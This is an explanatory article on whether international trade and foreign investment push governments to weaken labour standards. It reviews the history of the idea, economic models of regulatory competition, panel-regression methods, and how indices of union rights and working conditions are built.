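# Does trade competition drive a race to the bottom in labour standards? The empirical evidence

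## What the race-to-the-bottom claim says

A race to the bottom in labour standards happens when governments weaken worker protections because competing countries have weakened theirs or seem about to. The claim that international trade sets off such races is more than two hundred years old. The argument is that safety rules, the right to strike and limits on working hours all tend to raise the cost of labour, so exporters can lose orders to cheaper foreign rivals and investors can build their factories in another country. A government that fears either loss will hesitate to ask more of employers than its competitors do, and may end up asking less.

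For most of its history, the claim rested on argument and anecdote. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, date the first rigorous tests to the mid-2000s, when researchers had begun compiling records of how well countries respect workers' rights in practice.

### Standards, trade and investment

Labour standards are the rules that protect workers, and how far employers and governments respect them. They cover collective labour rights (to form unions, bargain collectively and strike) and working conditions (hours, safety, contract type and pay). Mosley, in *Labor Rights and Multinational Production*, notes that specialists sometimes call the collective rights "core standards" and the individual conditions "cash standards". She expects the two to move together, though not perfectly. For example, a government can jail union organisers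 while factory wages rise.

Labour laws are the protections a country has written down, while labour practices are how far employers respect those protections and officials enforce them. The two can differ widely. Mosley describes employers blacklisting workers for using a right to organise that the law clearly gives them. A government under foreign pressure can also pass a strong labour code without hiring anyone to enforce it.

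Trade openness is a country's exports plus imports as a share of its national income. Our World in Data uses this ratio in *Trade as a share of GDP* (2026) and puts it at 63% for the world in 2022. Foreign direct investment (FDI) is investment that gives a foreign firm lasting control or influence over a business in the host country. OECD's *Main concepts and definitions of foreign direct investment* sets the statistical threshold at 10% of the voting power. A clothing brand that buys a foreign factory is making a direct investment. If the brand only orders shirts from an independent factory, the shirts count as trade and no FDI takes place. Either trade or FDI could put pressure on workers, and their effects may differ.

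### From the Sabbath to the social clause

Accounts of the race to the bottom usually start with Jacques Necker, the French statesman and financier, who published *Of the importance of religious opinions*, a defence of religion, in 1788. In it he responded to the objection that a weekly day of rest deprives the state of a seventh of its labour. Necker answered first that workers would gain nothing from abolishing the day of rest, because employers had more bargaining power and would soon pay the same weekly wage for seven days' work as they had for six. He then argued that national strength is relative, so a single country that abolished the Sabbath would probably gain an edge over other states, "but as soon as others followed their example, the advantage would disappear."

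Labour activists have since attributed a stronger claim to Necker. In *Globalizing Workers Rights*, Costello, Smith and Brecher (2007) say he warned that Sunday rest could not survive unless all nations observed it. Necker described the payoffs of a race: the first state to move would gain temporarily, no state would gain once all had moved, and workers would lose throughout. He did not predict that any state would start one.

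Both employers and reformers made the argument in the nineteenth century. Zandvliet (2019), in *Trade, investment and labour*, recounts a meeting of British wool manufacturers in 1831 who opposed an eleven-hour day, a ban on night work for children and a minimum working age of nine. They resolved that the measures would raise prices and hand their markets to foreign producers. Charles Hindley, a Member of Parliament who had backed the legislation, accepted the same premise but suggested that states settle labour conditions by treaty, as they had done with the slave trade. In 1855 the industrialist Daniel Legrand called an international labour law the only possible solution. Huberman and Meissner (2009), in *Riding the Wave of Trade*, quote the German chancellor Otto von Bismarck as saying that Germany could fix a normal working day alone only if it were self-sufficient and had a Chinese wall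 around it.

Diplomacy followed slowly. Fifteen states met in Berlin in 1890 and adopted five voluntary resolutions on subjects such as mining, Sunday labour and child labour. France and Italy made a firmer agreement in 1904. France lowered tariffs on Italian goods and promised equal treatment for Italian migrants, while Italy agreed to enforce a set of labour standards at home. Zandvliet also points out that European states passed many labour laws in these decades without waiting for a treaty, which casts doubt on Legrand's "only possible solution".

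The victorious powers built the idea into the International Labour Organization (ILO), which they created in 1919 as part of the Treaty of Versailles. The ILO works mainly through conventions, which are specific standards that governments must apply once they ratify them. Bellace (2016) traces the use of conventions to Edward Phelan, one of the British drafters, who knew that Britain was unlikely to commit to a standard unless its competitors did too. The founders expressed the same worry in the preamble to the ILO constitution, where they described any nation's failure to adopt humane working conditions as an obstacle to other nations that want to improve theirs. They were also responding to trade union demands and wanted to contain Bolshevism, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online.

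The ILO cannot impose trade sanctions, and by the 1990s unions wanted an instrument that could. They proposed a social clause, a provision in trade agreements that would make market access depend on respect for core labour standards. In *Fighting for Workers' Human Rights in the Global Economy*, the International Confederation of Free Trade Unions presented the clause as a response to members who felt that competition was undermining basic rights, and added that it did not want to reverse the opening of trade. Many developing countries suspected otherwise. According to the World Trade Organization (WTO), opponents among its members regarded the effort as a smokescreen for protectionism. The opponents largely won in the WTO's 1996 Singapore declaration, in which ministers committed themselves to core labour standards but named the ILO as the competent body and rejected the use of the standards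 for protectionist purposes. The question came up again at Seattle and at Doha, where ministers reaffirmed the Singapore text in 2001, according to the Organization of American States. Unions had more success with smaller agreements, and Mosley lists labour provisions in United States deals with Cambodia, Jordan and Central America.

### Who asserts it and who denies it

The language of the claim has changed little. Zandvliet compares a demand by American unions in 1881 for protection against the "cheap labour of foreign countries" with a 2009 speech in which Ron Kirk, then United States Trade Representative, said that American workers should not have to compete against substandard labour practices. *Foreign Direct Investment, Global Value Chains, and Labor Rights* (Im and McLaren, 2021) takes the journalist Robert Kuttner as a representative critic. Kuttner argues that mobile jobs and investment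 give countries an incentive to hold down wages and social protection. *Could a bad Brexit deal reduce workers' rights across Europe?*, a report by Andriescu and Giles from Britain's Trades Union Congress, is framed around a similar account of governments undercutting one another to attract foreign direct investment.

The political scientist Daniel Drezner has called the race to the bottom a myth that survives because it is useful to activists and to companies that would like to blame competition for their own misconduct. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, goes further and describes globalization as a "race to the top". The OECD's *Policy Competition for Foreign Direct Investment* found little direct evidence of a global race, but it did find many governments competing for investors with incentives.

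Both sides often argue from trends, which cannot show on their own whether trade affected labour standards. Cato's writers cite a fall in the share of children doing unsuitable or unsafe work, from 16% in 2000 to under 10% in 2020. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi chart two datasets in which labour practices worsened in many countries as globalization advanced. Both trends can be real, since child labour can decline while governments grow harsher towards unions.

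### Three links

The claim is easier to test in pieces. Olney (2013), in *A race to the bottom?*, splits it into two predictions, that multinationals invest where standards are lower and that countries undercut each other to attract them. It helps to add a step between the two, because a government acts on what it thinks investors want:

1. Firms or buyers favour places with weaker labour standards.
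2. Governments believe that they do.
3. Governments therefore weaken their laws or their enforcement.

Davies and Vadlamannati (2011), in *A Race to the Bottom in Labour Standards?*, argue that politicians may race to cut standards if they believe this attracts investment, even if it does not. For example, two neighbouring governments might each be convinced that garment buyers will leave for the other country, and both cut their labour inspectorates. If the buyers care mainly about delivery times and never notice the cuts, standards will have fallen in both countries, but a study of where buyers place their orders would find no preference for weak standards. Such a mistake could last a long time, because a government cannot observe which factories would have come or stayed under a different policy.

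Conversely, firms may prefer weak standards without setting off a race, because voters and unions block the cuts or because governments find it easier to offer tax breaks. Evidence about firms' preferences therefore cannot prove or refute a race without evidence about what governments do. Governments' beliefs are harder to observe than either, and researchers mostly have to infer them from policy.

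### Rival hypotheses

A full-blown race is one of several things that competition might produce. Each leaves a somewhat different trace.

| Hypothesis | What happens | Pattern in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Race in law | Governments repeal or dilute protections after their competitors do | Legal protections fall, most of all where competitors have just cut theirs |
| Race only in enforcement | Governments keep the statutes and tolerate violations | Laws hold steady or improve while practices worsen, following worse practices among competitors |
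| Regulatory chill | Governments put off improvements until competitors move | Standards seldom fall; they rise after competitors raise theirs and otherwise stall |
| Climb to the top | Trade or foreign investment raises standards | Standards rise with openness or FDI |
| No effect | Domestic politics and income decide | Openness, FDI and competitors' standards predict nothing once the analysis accounts for domestic causes |

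One way trade can raise standards is the California effect, in which exporting countries adopt the higher standards of the countries they sell to. It can be distinguished from a race to the bottom because a country's standards follow those of its customers rather than those of its competitors.

These distinctions are hard to draw in real data. If standards in competing countries move together, they may be falling or rising, so a researcher has to look separately at what happens after a competitor's standards drop. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi criticise earlier work for not doing so. If laws improve while recorded violations increase, the cause could be a race to the bottom in enforcement. But Davies and Vadlamannati note that workers who learn of better treatment abroad may demand the same and file more complaints, which would raise the count of violations in a country where conditions are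 improving.

Regulatory chill is the hardest case to test because it consists of improvements that did not happen. For that reason, Daniel Esty and Damien Geradin thought in 1998 that it was impossible to prove. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi propose an indirect test. If countries improve their labour practices when their main competitors do, then some countries' failure to improve is probably due to their competitors' failure to improve. This inference assumes that pro-worker groups always push for improvements and that fear of losing business holds those improvements back. Countries that simply imitated good policies abroad would produce the same pattern, so the test can support the chill hypothesis but not establish it.

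The hypotheses can also hold at the same time for different protections. Messerschmidt and Janz, in *Unravelling the 'race to the bottom' argument*, expect governments to strengthen rights that have no direct cost for foreign investors, such as collective bargaining, and to compete by weakening those that directly raise the wage bill, such as overtime pay.

### Regressions, fixed effects and instruments

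Most of the evidence comes from panel regressions. A panel is a dataset that follows the same units over time; Davies and Vadlamannati's covers 148 developing countries from 1985 to 2002. A regression estimates how much an outcome differs, on average, when a supposed cause differs by one unit and the other measured factors stay the same. In this field a typical one looks like this:

standards(i,t) = β × openness(i,t) + controls(i,t) + a(i) + b(t) + error(i,t)

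Here i is the country, t is the year, and the controls are measured factors such as national income. If higher scores mean better protection, a negative β suggests that openness lowers standards, and a positive β suggests that it raises them. To test whether governments follow one another, researchers replace openness with the average standards of a country's competitors. A positive β then means that standards move together. An estimate is statistically significant when chance alone would rarely produce one so far from zero. An insignificant estimate with a wide margin of error is only weak evidence against a race to the bottom, because the data may be consistent with a sizeable race as well as with none.

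The terms a(i) and b(t) are fixed effects. The country effect a(i) absorbs everything about a country that stays constant over the period, such as its legal tradition or geography, so the regression compares each country with itself in other years. Without this term, trade might appear to explain the strong unions of a small, rich, open country that had them long before it traded much. The year effect b(t) absorbs shocks that hit every country at once, such as a world recession. Because the country effect removes all lasting differences between countries, there may be little variation left to study where standards change slowly.

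Fixed effects do not control for causes that change over time. Im and McLaren give the example of a pro-business party that takes office, restricts unions and cuts corporate taxes. Foreign investment surges while labour rights decline, and a regression shows a strong negative link between the two, although the investment did not cause the decline. Causation can also run in reverse, if investors respond to labour standards, or in both directions, if two governments respond to each other's standards.

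The standard remedy is an instrument, a variable that shifts the supposed cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Suppose a large importing country cuts its clothing tariffs for domestic reasons. Countries that export clothing then sell more, whichever party governs them. A researcher can estimate how much of each country's trade the tariff cut explains, then test whether labour standards changed with that part alone. The instrument would fail if the importing country had offered the lower tariff on condition that its suppliers respect union rights, because the condition itself could change standards.

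Because countries' labour standards can influence one another, Davies and Vadlamannati use other countries' characteristics as instruments for those countries' standards. A competitor's income, for example, affects its own labour standards and, they assume, does not depend on other countries' standards. A sceptic could reply that a boom in a competing country also changes demand for its neighbours' exports, and so might affect their workers even if its own labour standards stayed the same.

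## What economic models predict

Necker's argument about the day of rest describes what economists now call a prisoner's dilemma. Each party gains by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if neither had. Heintz (2002), in *Global Labor Standards*, also calls the race to the bottom a prisoner's dilemma, and lists the wish to prevent such a race among the most common arguments for international rules.

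Suppose that countries A and B compete for the same factories, and that each can keep high labour standards or cut them. The table shows each government's payoff, meaning how well it thinks its country would do, with A's number first.

| | B keeps high standards | B cuts |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps high standards** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A cuts** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B keeps its standards high, A gets 4 by cutting its own and 3 by keeping them high. If B cuts, A gets 2 by cutting and 1 by keeping its standards high. A therefore cuts in either case, and so does B. Both end up with 2, when they could have had 3 by keeping standards high, because neither has an advantage over the other once both have cut.

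This result depends on the payoff of 4 for cutting standards alone. Suppose that cutting alone yields only 2.5, perhaps because few factories would move. A now does better to keep high standards as long as B does (3 against 2.5), and the dilemma disappears. But A would still cut if it expected B to cut (2 against 1), so it should keep high standards only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. Two governments that distrusted each other could still both cut, but a credible promise to keep high standards would now be enough to stop them. In the original game, each would gain by breaking that promise.

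Heintz gives several reasons why cutting labour standards might bring little gain. Better treatment may raise effort and cooperation at work, and children who stay in school become more productive adults. Heintz argues that employers may still not adopt better standards without a law, even when they would be profitable, because they are stuck in a low-wage, low-productivity pattern or look only to short-term profit. Heintz concedes that researchers still had to show when these benefits appear in an international setting.

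Opponents of global standards argue that poor countries compete mainly through cheap labour, so strict standards everywhere would cost their workers jobs. For such a country, the outcome in which everyone has high standards might be worth less than 2. Low standards would then be a reasonable choice, and an international agreement to raise them would make the country worse off.

### Slope and shift

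Real governments choose among many levels of protection. A reaction function gives the standard a government would choose for each standard its competitors might choose. Suppose that an index measures standards, with higher numbers for better protection, and that each of two countries follows the same rule:

own standard = 6 + 0.4 × the other country's standard

Both countries settle at 10, because 6 + 0.4 × 10 = 10 and neither then wants to change. Economists call this a Nash equilibrium.

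Suppose the 6 in A's rule falls to 5, perhaps because its factories have become easier to move abroad. A first cuts its standard to 9. B responds by cutting to 9.6, which leads A to cut again, to about 8.84. The cuts get smaller until A settles at about 8.8 and B at about 9.5. B's rule has not changed, so its drop of about half a point comes entirely from following A. If the 6 falls to 5 in both countries' rules, both settle at about 8.3.

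The 0.4 is the slope of the reaction function, which measures how much governments follow each other. The change from 6 to 5 is a shift, meaning that something such as globalization has lowered the standard a government would choose even if its competitors changed nothing. The slope amplifies the shift, so when both countries' starting numbers fall by 1, standards fall by about 1.7. It amplifies increases in the same way, so if both numbers rose from 6 to 7, standards in both countries would rise to about 11.7. Because the slope is less than 1, each response is smaller than the move that provoked it, and standards settle far above zero.

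For this reason, Davies and Vadlamannati treat a positive slope as necessary for a race to the bottom, but not as proof of one. Im and McLaren contrast their work with that of Davies and Vadlamannati and of Olney. Those studies estimate the slope of the reaction functions, while Im and McLaren ask which way globalization shifts them.

Im and McLaren describe a model by Davies and Vadlamannati that explains why the slope might be positive when countries compete for investment. When one country strengthens its workers' bargaining power, some multinationals move to a rival. The rival then has more investors, so it can strengthen its own workers' bargaining power too.

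Standards can also fall when governments do not follow each other at all. Skak (2003), in *Economic Integration, International Capital Movements, and Labour Standards*, models two countries where unions keep wages from falling. Stricter standards therefore drive capital abroad and raise unemployment. Each government weighs the interests of employed workers against average income, and its preferred standard, on a scale from 0 to 1, is:

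home standard = 1 − b × (1 + g × foreign standard)

Here b is larger for governments that care more about average income, and g measures how integrated the two economies are. The slope is negative, so a government relaxes its rules when the other country tightens. Strict rules abroad raise income at home, so each further restriction there would reduce income by more. Yet greater integration lowers standards in both countries. If b is one third in both, raising g from 0.4 to 0.9 lowers each country's standard from about 0.59 to 0.51. Full integration would lower it only to 0.5.

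In Skak's model, each government cuts labour standards because capital has become more mobile. A rival's cuts alone would lead it to tighten its own standards, so this is not strictly a race in which governments cut because their rivals have. A researcher who tested only whether governments follow each other's cuts would find the opposite, and might wrongly conclude that competition had not harmed workers. The downward shift also follows almost directly from Skak's assumption that strict standards cost more income as integration increases.

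In Skak's model, two governments with the same priorities would both gain by agreeing on a stricter common standard. Each would also gain by signing the agreement and then not applying it, so Skak expects governments to implement it reluctantly unless it provides for monitoring and sanctions. If the governments' priorities differ, a common minimum will typically harm the country that cares less about protecting employed workers. Both could still gain from an agreement that raised each country's standards but let them differ.

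### Bargaining rights and mobile firms

Im and McLaren's model of collective bargaining was designed to study shifts. Multinational firms from a rich "North" each place part of their production in one of several "Southern" host countries. Events happen in a fixed order:

1. Each host government decides how strong its workers' bargaining rights will be.
2. Firms decide whether to pay the cost of entering the industry.
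3. Each firm learns how expensive it would be to operate in each host, chooses one and pays a set-up cost that it cannot recover.
4. The firm and its workers bargain over the surplus, which is the revenue left after paying for labour at the going wage.
5. Firms produce, and workers receive their wages and their share of the surplus.

By the fourth step the firm has already sunk its money, so it would rather share the surplus than produce nothing. Stronger rights give workers a larger share.

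Suppose one government raises that share from 20% to 25%. The direct benefit is that its workers earn more from every firm that comes. But firms foresee the higher bill, and some choose another host. Im and McLaren call this the competition effect, and it is the one critics of globalization emphasise. The change also affects the economy as a whole. For example, investing becomes slightly less profitable on average, so fewer firms enter the industry and consumers everywhere have fewer products to choose from. The government strengthens rights until the direct benefit of going further no longer exceeds the losses.

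In the model, when producing across borders becomes cheaper, firms move more tasks to the host countries, but bargaining rights do not change. Critics would instead expect governments to weaken those rights, because each multinational now brings more work and governments would be more afraid of losing it.

This happens because consumers spend a fixed share of their income on the firms' products and firms charge a fixed percentage above cost. If consumers spend 30% of their income on these products and a quarter of the revenue is surplus, the total surplus is 7.5% of world income, whatever it costs to produce abroad. Savings from cheaper production abroad go to consumers as lower prices. Each dollar of income then buys more, so the real gain from a larger workers' share and the real loss from driving firms away grow in the same proportion, which leaves the best choice unchanged.

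That balance probably would not hold exactly outside the model. If cheaper products led people to spend a larger share of their income on them, the surplus would grow, and the gains and losses might no longer grow at the same rate. Still, more foreign investment does not automatically give a government a reason to weaken workers' rights, because it also gives workers more to bargain over.

Adding host countries, by contrast, weakens bargaining rights in the model, and they approach zero as the number of similar hosts grows without limit. The benefit of stronger rights shrinks with a country's share of the firms, but the number of firms the country would drive away does not. As a hypothetical example, suppose a host that raises its workers' share by one percentage point loses half a percentage point of all the world's multinationals. With five identical hosts, each attracts 20% of the firms,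 so the host loses one in forty of its own. With fifty, each attracts 2%, so it loses one in four.

The result describes a limit, so it gives little idea of how far rights would fall with, say, twenty competitors. It also assumes that the hosts are very similar and that stronger rights can only deter firms. Im and McLaren acknowledge that their model could be called biased towards finding a race to the bottom, since strong rights may attract firms that want skilled workers or a better reputation with consumers.

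The model predicts zero bargaining rights partly because their only purpose in it is to transfer income from foreign firms to local workers, so even a closed economy would have no reason for them. Real workers also bargain with domestic employers. More realistically, competition among many host countries might remove only the extra protection that foreign investment had made worthwhile, and leave whatever domestic politics would have produced anyway.

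### Working conditions and who pays for them

In *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, Im and McLaren (2023) built a companion model for working conditions such as safety, breaks and clean toilets. They assume that better conditions reduce output per worker, setting aside improvements that pay for themselves, and that workers care more about conditions, relative to pay, as their pay rises. In a closed economy, a 10% improvement in conditions lowers workers' real income by 10%. Employers who compete for staff already offer the mix of pay and conditions that workers want, so a government cannot improve on it.

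Opening to trade raises standards in two ways. Countries specialise in the tasks they do best, which raises incomes, and workers with higher incomes want better conditions. The government also gains a reason to demand more than employers offer, because foreigners now pay part of the bill. When a country tightens its rules, its workers produce less, their output becomes scarcer and its price rises. For a small improvement in conditions, the percentage fall in wages is:

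percentage improvement × (r + (1 − r) / N)

N is the number of countries, and r is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher when one country's workers can easily replace another's. If r is 0.75, a 10% improvement in labour standards costs about 10% of wages in a closed economy, 8.75% with two countries and 7.75% with ten. The cost never falls below 7.5%, however many countries join, because each country keeps some power over the price of its speciality.

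In this version, standards rise with every country that joins the world economy. They become stricter than economic efficiency would justify because each government ignores the costs it passes on to foreigners. The favourable price change, which economists call a terms-of-trade effect, is a rise in the value of a country's exports relative to its imports.

Im and McLaren then drop the assumption that each country has its own speciality, and consider one Northern country and several Southern ones whose workers are interchangeable. The first Southern country to link up with the North raises its standards, for the same reasons as before. Each additional Southern country lowers standards, because competition pushes down Southern wages and because work moves elsewhere when one country tightens its rules. With enough Southern countries, this race to the bottom among countries that are already trading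 returns wages and working conditions to the level of a closed economy, but not below it.

Some evidence suggests that similarity matters in practice. Im and McLaren cite a study by Ahn, Choi and Chung of South Korea's sharp minimum-wage increases in 2017 and 2018. It found that Korean firms with foreign affiliates moved some production abroad, but only to their subsidiaries in East Asia.

The power to pass on costs is also central to *The Race to the Bottom, from the Bottom* (Chau and Kanbur 2006), which models standards in poor countries that compete to sell to the North. If a safety rule adds a dollar to the cost of a shirt, a country that makes a large share of the world's shirts might see the world price rise by 60 cents, so its own producers and workers bear only 40. A small exporter cannot move the world price and bears the whole dollar. Large exporters therefore have more reason to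 tighten standards than small ones.

In Chau and Kanbur's model, whether standards race downwards depends on how Northern demand responds to prices, the relative size of the large exporters and the market share of the small ones. Northern demand also determines whether one exporter's tightening of standards leads another to tighten or relax its own. In their working paper, Chau and Kanbur (2000) describe a Southern race as "possible but not inevitable". They also find that Northern tariffs undermine Southern standards, which counts against using tariffs to protect Southern workers.

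In *Trade and labour standards*, Chen and Dar‐Brodeur (2020) deliberately model a setting that favours a race to the bottom, in which developing countries compete for export markets and their governments have an incentive to lower their own firms' costs. Governments in the model still set standards that give workers more than they would receive without intervention. Im and McLaren point out that the model's employers have monopsony power, meaning they can hold pay down because workers have few alternatives. In standard economic theory, a moderate wage floor can lead such employers to hire more people, so protecting workers need not conflict with exporting more. The result may therefore not hold where employers compete hard for workers.

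### Why theory leaves the direction open

A single country can face opposing pressures at the same time, as Im and McLaren illustrate with Mexico from the 1990s onward. Their model of working conditions predicts that the North American Free Trade Agreement would raise Mexican standards by linking Mexico to a richer economy with different skills. It also predicts that China's entry into the WTO would lower them, because China competed for the same kinds of work. The model gives the direction of each effect but not its size, so it does not predict whether Mexican workers gained or lost overall.

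The prediction also depends on who sets the standards. *How Bad is Globalization for Labour Standards in the North?* (2010) models a North where trade unions set standards and a South with no unions and worse conditions. Trade between the two can lower Northern standards, although the estimated effect is small. Im and McLaren's model of working conditions has no unions, and opening to trade raises standards even in its least favourable case.

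Both of Im and McLaren's models also assume a government that tries to make its own people as well off as possible. A government that depends on factory owners for support would put less weight on workers' gains, and might weaken protections even without foreign competition. If it blamed foreign competitors, the claim would be hard to check, because the law would look the same whatever the cause.

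Finally, both models assume that whatever standard a government chooses is enforced. They leave out governments that pass a strict law and then decline to enforce it, as Skak expects of governments that sign agreements. The models therefore cannot predict whether competition will affect the laws or their enforcement.

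## How labour standards are measured across countries

Most researchers count abuses that other people report, because they cannot observe for themselves how employers and police treat unions in 150 countries. Kucera's *Measuring trade union rights* provides a checklist for this, listing 37 ways in which a country can violate collective labour rights, from the murder of organisers to a rule that unions need official approval to bargain. Mosley and Uno later applied the checklist to every year from 1985 to 2002, and most cross-country studies of trade, foreign investment and labour rights use their scores.

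### Thirty-seven violations

The checklist has six parts: basic liberties such as assembly, the right to form and join unions, other union activities, collective bargaining, strikes, and rights in export processing zones, where governments offer exporters special terms. Coders read the US State Department's annual human rights reports, the findings of two ILO supervisory committees, and the international trade union confederation's yearly survey of violations. They enter 1 for each kind of violation that occurred at least once in the year and 0 for the rest, then multiply each 1 by a weight for severity. Most weights lie between 1 and 2, but a general ban on unions or on collective bargaining has a weight of 10.

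Suppose that the reports on an invented country mention five kinds of violation in one year:

| Violation | Weight | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Unions need prior permission to form | 1.5 | Law |
| Civil servants may not join unions | 2 | Law |
| Workers in export processing zones have fewer rights | 2 | Law |
| Police arrested union organisers | 2 | Practice |
| Employers dismissed union members | 1.5 | Practice |

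The legal violations add up to 5.5 and the practical ones to 3.5. *Trade-based Diffusion of Labor Rights* (Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash, 2009) reverses the scale so that higher scores mean better protection. Scores for laws then run from 0 to 28.5 and scores for practices from 0 to 27.5. The invented country gets 28.5 − 5.5 = 23 for its laws and 27.5 − 3.5 = 24 for its practices, both close to the averages in the paper's data (22.9 and 22.5).

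The weights of the 21 legal items add up to 51, and those of the 16 practical items to 35.5. The limits of 28.5 and 27.5 therefore seem to reflect the worst records coders found, and a country can score zero without committing every violation on the list.

Suppose a second country bans unions and collective bargaining altogether. Its score for laws drops by 20 points, to 8.5. But it may have no organisers to arrest or union members to dismiss, and if the reports mention nothing else, it gets a perfect 27.5 for practices.

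Cases like this may partly explain why the two scores are only weakly correlated. Greenhill and colleagues report a correlation of 0.27 and Davies and Vadlamannati report 0.20, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Squaring these numbers shows that differences in laws account for only 4% to 7% of the variation in practices. Much of the mismatch is probably real, since governments leave good laws unenforced, but some may come from the way the reports are written.

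Published accounts of the coding also differ on how many sources must report a violation for it to count. Davies and Vadlamannati write that all three must, while Greenhill and colleagues mention no such condition. Kucera's own later description of the method, in which one source is enough, supports Greenhill and colleagues. A rule requiring all three would exclude every abuse that only the unions had reported.

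### Newer and broader indices

*WorkR Dataset* (Barry, Cingranelli and Clay 2021) scores seven labour rights in law and in practice for each year from 1994 to 2010. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi use its measure of union rights in practice, a five-level scale from 0 (no protection) to 4 (full protection). This measure extends eight years beyond Mosley and Uno's scores but is much coarser, so a country whose police start arresting a few more organisers may well keep the same score.

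CIRIGHTS, a human rights database that Cingranelli co-leads, covers more recent years. Its score for worker rights laws has seven components, listed in the *Worker Rights Laws* entry of the University of Gothenburg's QoG data catalogue: forming unions, bargaining collectively, working hours, forced labour, children's rights, the minimum wage, and safety and health. Each contributes 0, 1 or 2 points, for a maximum of 14. A country's law earns 2 points on a component if it meets every relevant ILO standard, 1 if it misses one or two, and 0 if it misses more, according to *Do Labor Provisions in Trade Agreements Improve Labor Rights?* (Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso, 2026). Coders apply a similar rule to practice, using the State Department's reports.

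In Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso's sample of 105 developing countries from 1995 to 2021, the average score is 8.9 for law and 4.6 for practice. Practice scored higher than law in only 28 of 3,081 cases. Miravet and Martinez-Zarzoso also cite Kanbur and Ronconi's finding that countries with stricter labour laws tend to enforce them less intensively. Ranking countries by statutes alone could therefore get much of the order wrong.

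Kucera later helped to replace the original checklist with the Labour Rights Indicators, which use 108 criteria and nine sources: six from the ILO, national legislation, and the State Department and union reports. In *New labour rights indicators*, Kucera and Sari (2019) concede that the old weights reflected "one non-lawyer's impressionistic sense" of severity. For the new weights, they asked experts in labour law to rate the severity of each violation from 1 to 5, showed them the average ratings and let them revise their answers. Fourteen experts completed both rounds.

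Here 0 is the best score and 10 the worst. Coders add up the weights of all the violations they find, divide by 95 and multiply by 10. In Kucera and Sari's hypothetical example, a country with 24 kinds of violation has a weighted total of 42.29, which gives a score of about 4.5. A country that bans unions or collective bargaining outright gets 10 automatically. Kucera and Sari compare such cases to an insurance assessor's report on a wrecked car, which would not list the scratches. The rule gives a 10 to the second invented country above, which had a perfect record in practice because it banned unions.

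The United Nations adopted the method for Sustainable Development Goal indicator 8.8.2, which tracks compliance with union rights. The UN version draws on the ILO sources and national legislation but not on the State Department or the unions. The UN Statistics Division, in *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*, warns against using the indicator to compare countries, partly because reporting duties differ between governments that have ratified ILO conventions and those that have not.

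Other researchers code the law itself rather than reported abuses. *The CBR-LRI Dataset*, by Adams, Bastani and colleagues, describes an index from Cambridge's Centre for Business Research that covers labour laws in 117 countries from 1970 to 2013, with a legal source for every score. Its 40 items, each scored from 0 to 1, cover types of employment contract, working time, dismissal, employee representation and industrial action. WageIndicator's *Labour Rights Index* similarly codes current legislation in 145 countries. Neither index can detect a race to the bottom that occurs only in enforcement.

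| Index | Rights covered | Law or practice | Countries | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosley and Uno | Collective rights | Both | 148 developing | 1985–2002 |
| WorkR | Seven labour rights | Both | At least 144 | 1994–2010 |
| CIRIGHTS | Seven labour rights | Both | 192 | At least 1995–2021 |
| Labour Rights Indicators | Collective rights | Both | 185 | Five years between 2000 and 2015 |
| UN indicator 8.8.2 | Collective rights | Both, in one score | ILO members | 2015–2024 in the latest report |
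| CBR-LRI | Collective rights and working conditions | Law | 117 | 1970–2013 |

### When better reporting looks like worse treatment

An index of reported violations depends partly on how readily people report them. Kucera wrote that the main obstacle to better indicators was the lack of sources that are consistent across countries and over time. About two-thirds of recent complaints to the ILO's Committee on Freedom of Association came from Latin America, which Kucera and Sari take as a sign that unions there use the procedure more. Greenhill and colleagues found that richer developing countries had worse scores than poorer ones, and suspect that violations are more likely to be reported in more industrialised economies.

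The bias can be so extreme that Kucera and Sari dropped 14 of their 185 countries, including Somalia, South Sudan, Yemen and Afghanistan, when they calculated world trends, because the scores were implausibly good. The original checklist had a similar problem with repressive states. According to Kucera and Sari, Teitelbaum (2010) concluded from a statistical analysis that general bans on unions and on bargaining did not belong in a measure of union rights, because they did not fit the pattern of the other violations. Kucera and Sari think the mismatch more likely arises because reports on countries with such bans leave out the other violations.

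Fixed effects correct for lasting differences in reporting between countries and for worldwide improvements in a source, but not for attention that grows along with trade. If foreign clothing brands start buying from a country, journalists and campaigners may follow, and coders will then record abuses that nobody had written down before. Trade would appear to harm workers even if factory conditions had not changed. Trade can also appear less harmful than it is, because a government that crushes its unions to please investors may leave fewer incidents to report.

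### One victim or a thousand

A 0-or-1 code ignores the number of victims. A country in which employers dismissed one union member gets the same mark as a country in which they dismissed ten thousand. This puts large countries at a disadvantage because they are more likely to have at least one case of each type of violation, and Greenhill and colleagues find lower scores where populations are larger. The code also makes gradual change hard to detect, so it could miss a large decline in enforcement caused by a race to the bottom. If a government halves its labour inspectorate and illegal dismissals triple, the score stays the same as long as someone had reported a dismissal before.

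Kucera and Sari tried to fix this by also coding whether the worst abuses were widespread or systematic, but they left the results out of the scores because they doubted that different coders would agree. Their severity weights make little difference either, because the experts considered nearly everything on the list serious and the weights range only from about 1.45 to 2. The killing of a trade unionist is weighted less than 1.5 times as heavily as a flawed rule on which services must keep running during a strike.

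### Union rights are not wages or safety

Mosley and Uno's scores and the Labour Rights Indicators cover only collective rights. They leave out pay, hours and accidents, which are the subject of much of the public argument about globalization. Cingranelli defends the focus on unions in an article from Binghamton University. He calls the rights to unionise, bargain and strike "gateway rights" because governments rarely protect minimum wages, safety or working hours without them. Greenhill and colleagues also cite studies that link stronger collective rights to better pay and conditions.

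Collective rights and rules on working conditions can move in opposite directions. Messerschmidt and Janz cite research by Murillo on Latin America, where governments in the 1980s and 1990s mostly deregulated working conditions and seldom changed collective rights. In the 1990s, Colombia, Guatemala and Panama each strengthened collective rights while weakening the rules on working conditions. The Mosley and Uno index would show only the improvement in collective rights. If a study using this index finds no race to the bottom, that finding applies only to collective rights, and workers could still have lost overtime pay or protection against dismissal.

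### A decline on most measures

Despite their differences, most of these indices show union rights getting worse. In Davies and Vadlamannati's data, these rights declined both in law and in practice between 1985 and 2002, and declined faster in practice. CIRIGHTS also shows both declining up to 2021, with the largest decline in practice outside high-income countries.

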